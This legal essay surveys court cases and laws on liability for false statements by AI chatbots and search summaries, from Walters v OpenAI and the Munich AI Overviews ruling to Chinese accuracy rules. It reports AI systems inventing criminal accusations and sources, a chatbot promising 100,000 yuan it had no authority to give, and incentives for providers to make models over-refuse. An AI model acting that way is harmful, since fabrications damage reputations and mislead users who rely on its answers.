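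Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the judge gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to the think tank AEI, the judge noted that Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated general disclaimers. He had also received replies from ChatGPT stating that it couldn't access the internet or the link, and that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

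The judge's reasoning is narrower than OpenAI's own defence. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes the company as suggesting that its outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". The judge instead relied on what this particular reader had seen. Someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a confident answer, with only a standing notice under the chat window, has much less reason to doubt the answer than this reader did.

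Walters had attacked the reliance on disclaimers before the ruling. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his brief as calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after saying it may not be true. The comparison is a stronger argument against the general notice than against ChatGPT's warnings about the link, which gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust this summary.

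The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that the company knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and marketed it as a research tool anyway, but he offered no evidence that anyone there could have known that this output would probably be false. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge rejected the idea that a provider is automatically liable for every hallucination. He also reads the decision as implying that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice. If other courts accept that, public figures will find it very hard to win a lawsuit over a first, unexpected error.

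Finally, Walters had suffered no loss. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he admitted this at his deposition. He couldn't recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

#### When the provider has been told

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record he doesn't have. He says he complained to Google in 2023 and 2024 about earlier falsehoods, and wrote to its legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true.

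Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. She explained that a Delaware complaint needs only to describe a claim that could possibly succeed (Adams, 2026). The court in *Walters* had evidence about which disclaimers the reader saw, but Adams did not yet have any, so she left the question of disclaimers for later. She also held that Starbuck's earlier notices could support a finding of actual malice, because they might show that Google knew about the falsehoods and did nothing. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that point.

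Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He says Google's AI generated statements that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 unique users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted both allegations as possible at this early stage, but the chatbot's statements are weak evidence for them. A model can't count its past users from its weights, so unless Google gave it access to usage records, the exact figure is probably made up.

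It is unclear whether Google's tools were searching the web when they made the 22 statements. Starbuck alleges that they cited invented sources, which would fit answers from memory but could also happen if the tools had searched. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta over a false claim that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped it.

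### Defamation in search summaries

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries included the claim that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River over its sales practices. According to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited contained it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim, and Wolf River estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million.

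The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. The only ruling it reports is about which court should hear the case. Google asked too late to move it to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026.

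James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over summaries that said he was serving a life sentence for murder. The television series *Black Bird* is about how he befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence, so the model may have confused the two men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that the false summaries continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them.

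#### The Munich ruling

A court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about what Google showed for a search combining their shop's name with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said that the shop was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It also linked the companies to an unrelated business. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning about that business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

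LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement. The model had worded and structured the answer itself, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. An injunction under German law doesn't require fault, so the court didn't ask whether Google had been careless. It also denied Google the protection that EU law gives to services that host other people's content. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

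Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as translated by Connor of the broadcaster DW. The overview gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in *Walters*, although in that case ChatGPT had warned Riehl.

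The court held Google responsible because it alone controls the model and its algorithms. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claims. This part of the ruling would apply even more clearly to an answer from memory, because such an answer has no linked websites.

Another part of the court's reasoning wouldn't apply to answers from memory. The judges said Google could have compared the overview with the pages it summarised, and that it failed to do so even after the publishers complained. When a model answers from memory, the provider has no such pages and would have to find evidence elsewhere. Because the publishers had complained, the court didn't decide whether a duty to check begins only when someone complains.

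The court ordered Google to stop making specific claims about the companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had already added a warning to the overview not to confuse the shop with the other business. That was not enough, because the summaries varied and Google had not made a binding promise. Such an order is hard to follow exactly, since a model can word the same claim in many ways. The safest way to comply would be to show no overview for the company's name, which would amount to another name filter.

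Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The order is only interim and awarded no damages.

### Advice to customers and patients

A chatbot's false statement can also cause loss without damaging anyone's reputation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 that the airline was liable for what its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt. His grandmother had died, and the chatbot said he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy didn't allow refunds after travel. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called the argument remarkable.

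The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Its decision doesn't bind other courts. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, because the conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. But the principle that the tribunal applied, that a business is responsible for the information it gives customers on its own website, doesn't depend on the technology.

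Some American states have passed laws on chatbots that act like health professionals.

- Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and some supporting work. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.
- Nevada prohibited AI providers in 2025 from claiming that their systems can provide mental or behavioural health care.
- California has banned AI products since January 2026 from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

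These laws regulate the role a chatbot plays, not the accuracy of its statements. Sound therapeutic advice could break the Illinois law. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose wouldn't break the California law if it doesn't claim to be a doctor, and someone injured by that dose would have to rely on general rules, such as negligence.

A broader bill, S7263, introduced in New York in 2025, would make a chatbot's operator liable for substantive advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, could lawfully give. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defence. Operators would have a strong reason to make their chatbots decline many medical and legal questions, including ones the chatbots could answer correctly. People who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. Unlike the sanctions on lawyers who filed invented cases, the bill would hold the operator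 responsible instead of the person who relied on the chatbot.

### China's accuracy rule

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, impose one of the few direct legal duties on the accuracy of a model's statements. Providers must take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A draft from April 2023 went further and required the content itself to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed.

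The same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Accuracy is no defence, so a true account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 could break these rules even if it satisfied the accuracy rule.

In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that sets tests for the political limits. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 percent of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The 5 percent cap stops a provider from blocking every question about politics. It doesn't ensure that the answers are accurate, because a model can pass by repeating the official position.

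The accuracy duty is limited in practice, as one court case shows. In a judgment reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a man to whom a chatbot had given wrong information about a university. The chatbot had promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, which was liable only if it had been at fault. It found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken steps to improve accuracy.

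### A proposed duty to tell the truth

Defamation and data protection law protect the people a false statement is about. Neither helps a student who learns a wrong date or a researcher who follows a misleading reference. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call such output "careless speech". They argue that each error may be too small to justify a lawsuit, but together they could gradually degrade science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies depend on.

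"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties of truth in EU law, in particular sectors, and therefore proposes a new duty for providers of both specialised and general-purpose models. The proposal draws on, among other things, the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court discussed that ruling in 2026 and found that AI Overviews go well beyond autocomplete because they give an answer instead of suggesting a question.

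EU law has not moved far in this direction since. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, one of the laws that the three had examined. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for injuries and damaged property, but not for reputational harm. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so it is uncertain whether the directive would cover an injury caused by a false answer.

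Free speech is a serious obstacle to a general duty in the United States because the Constitution protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is less clear. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does. The Munich court gave AI-generated opinions weaker protection than human ones because AI opinions come from an algorithm instead of a person's convictions and mainly serve Google's business. Even if a model has no right to speak, its users may have a right to receive information, and a strict duty could reduce what they receive.

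The burden on providers would depend on what the duty required. No provider could promise that a general assistant will never state a falsehood. A provider penalized for each error would make its model abstain more, which would also remove many correct answers. A duty to take reasonable steps would be easier to meet. It could require providers to test how often their models are wrong, show uncertainty and correct errors that people report. Large companies already do some of this, but a small developer that releases an open model can't easily correct copies that other people are running.

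The hardest objection is that someone has to decide what is true. If the government decides, the duty can become a tool of censorship, as the political limits in China show. If providers decide, a few companies gain even more influence over what people believe. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open, democratic processes to guide how models are aligned with truth. That would be slow for the millions of small facts that models get wrong, and a majority can be mistaken. The objection is much weaker for a birth date or a court citation, which anyone can check against a record, than for disputed history or politics. A duty limited to checkable facts would avoid most of the danger and still cover the claims about Holmen, Walters and Wolf River.
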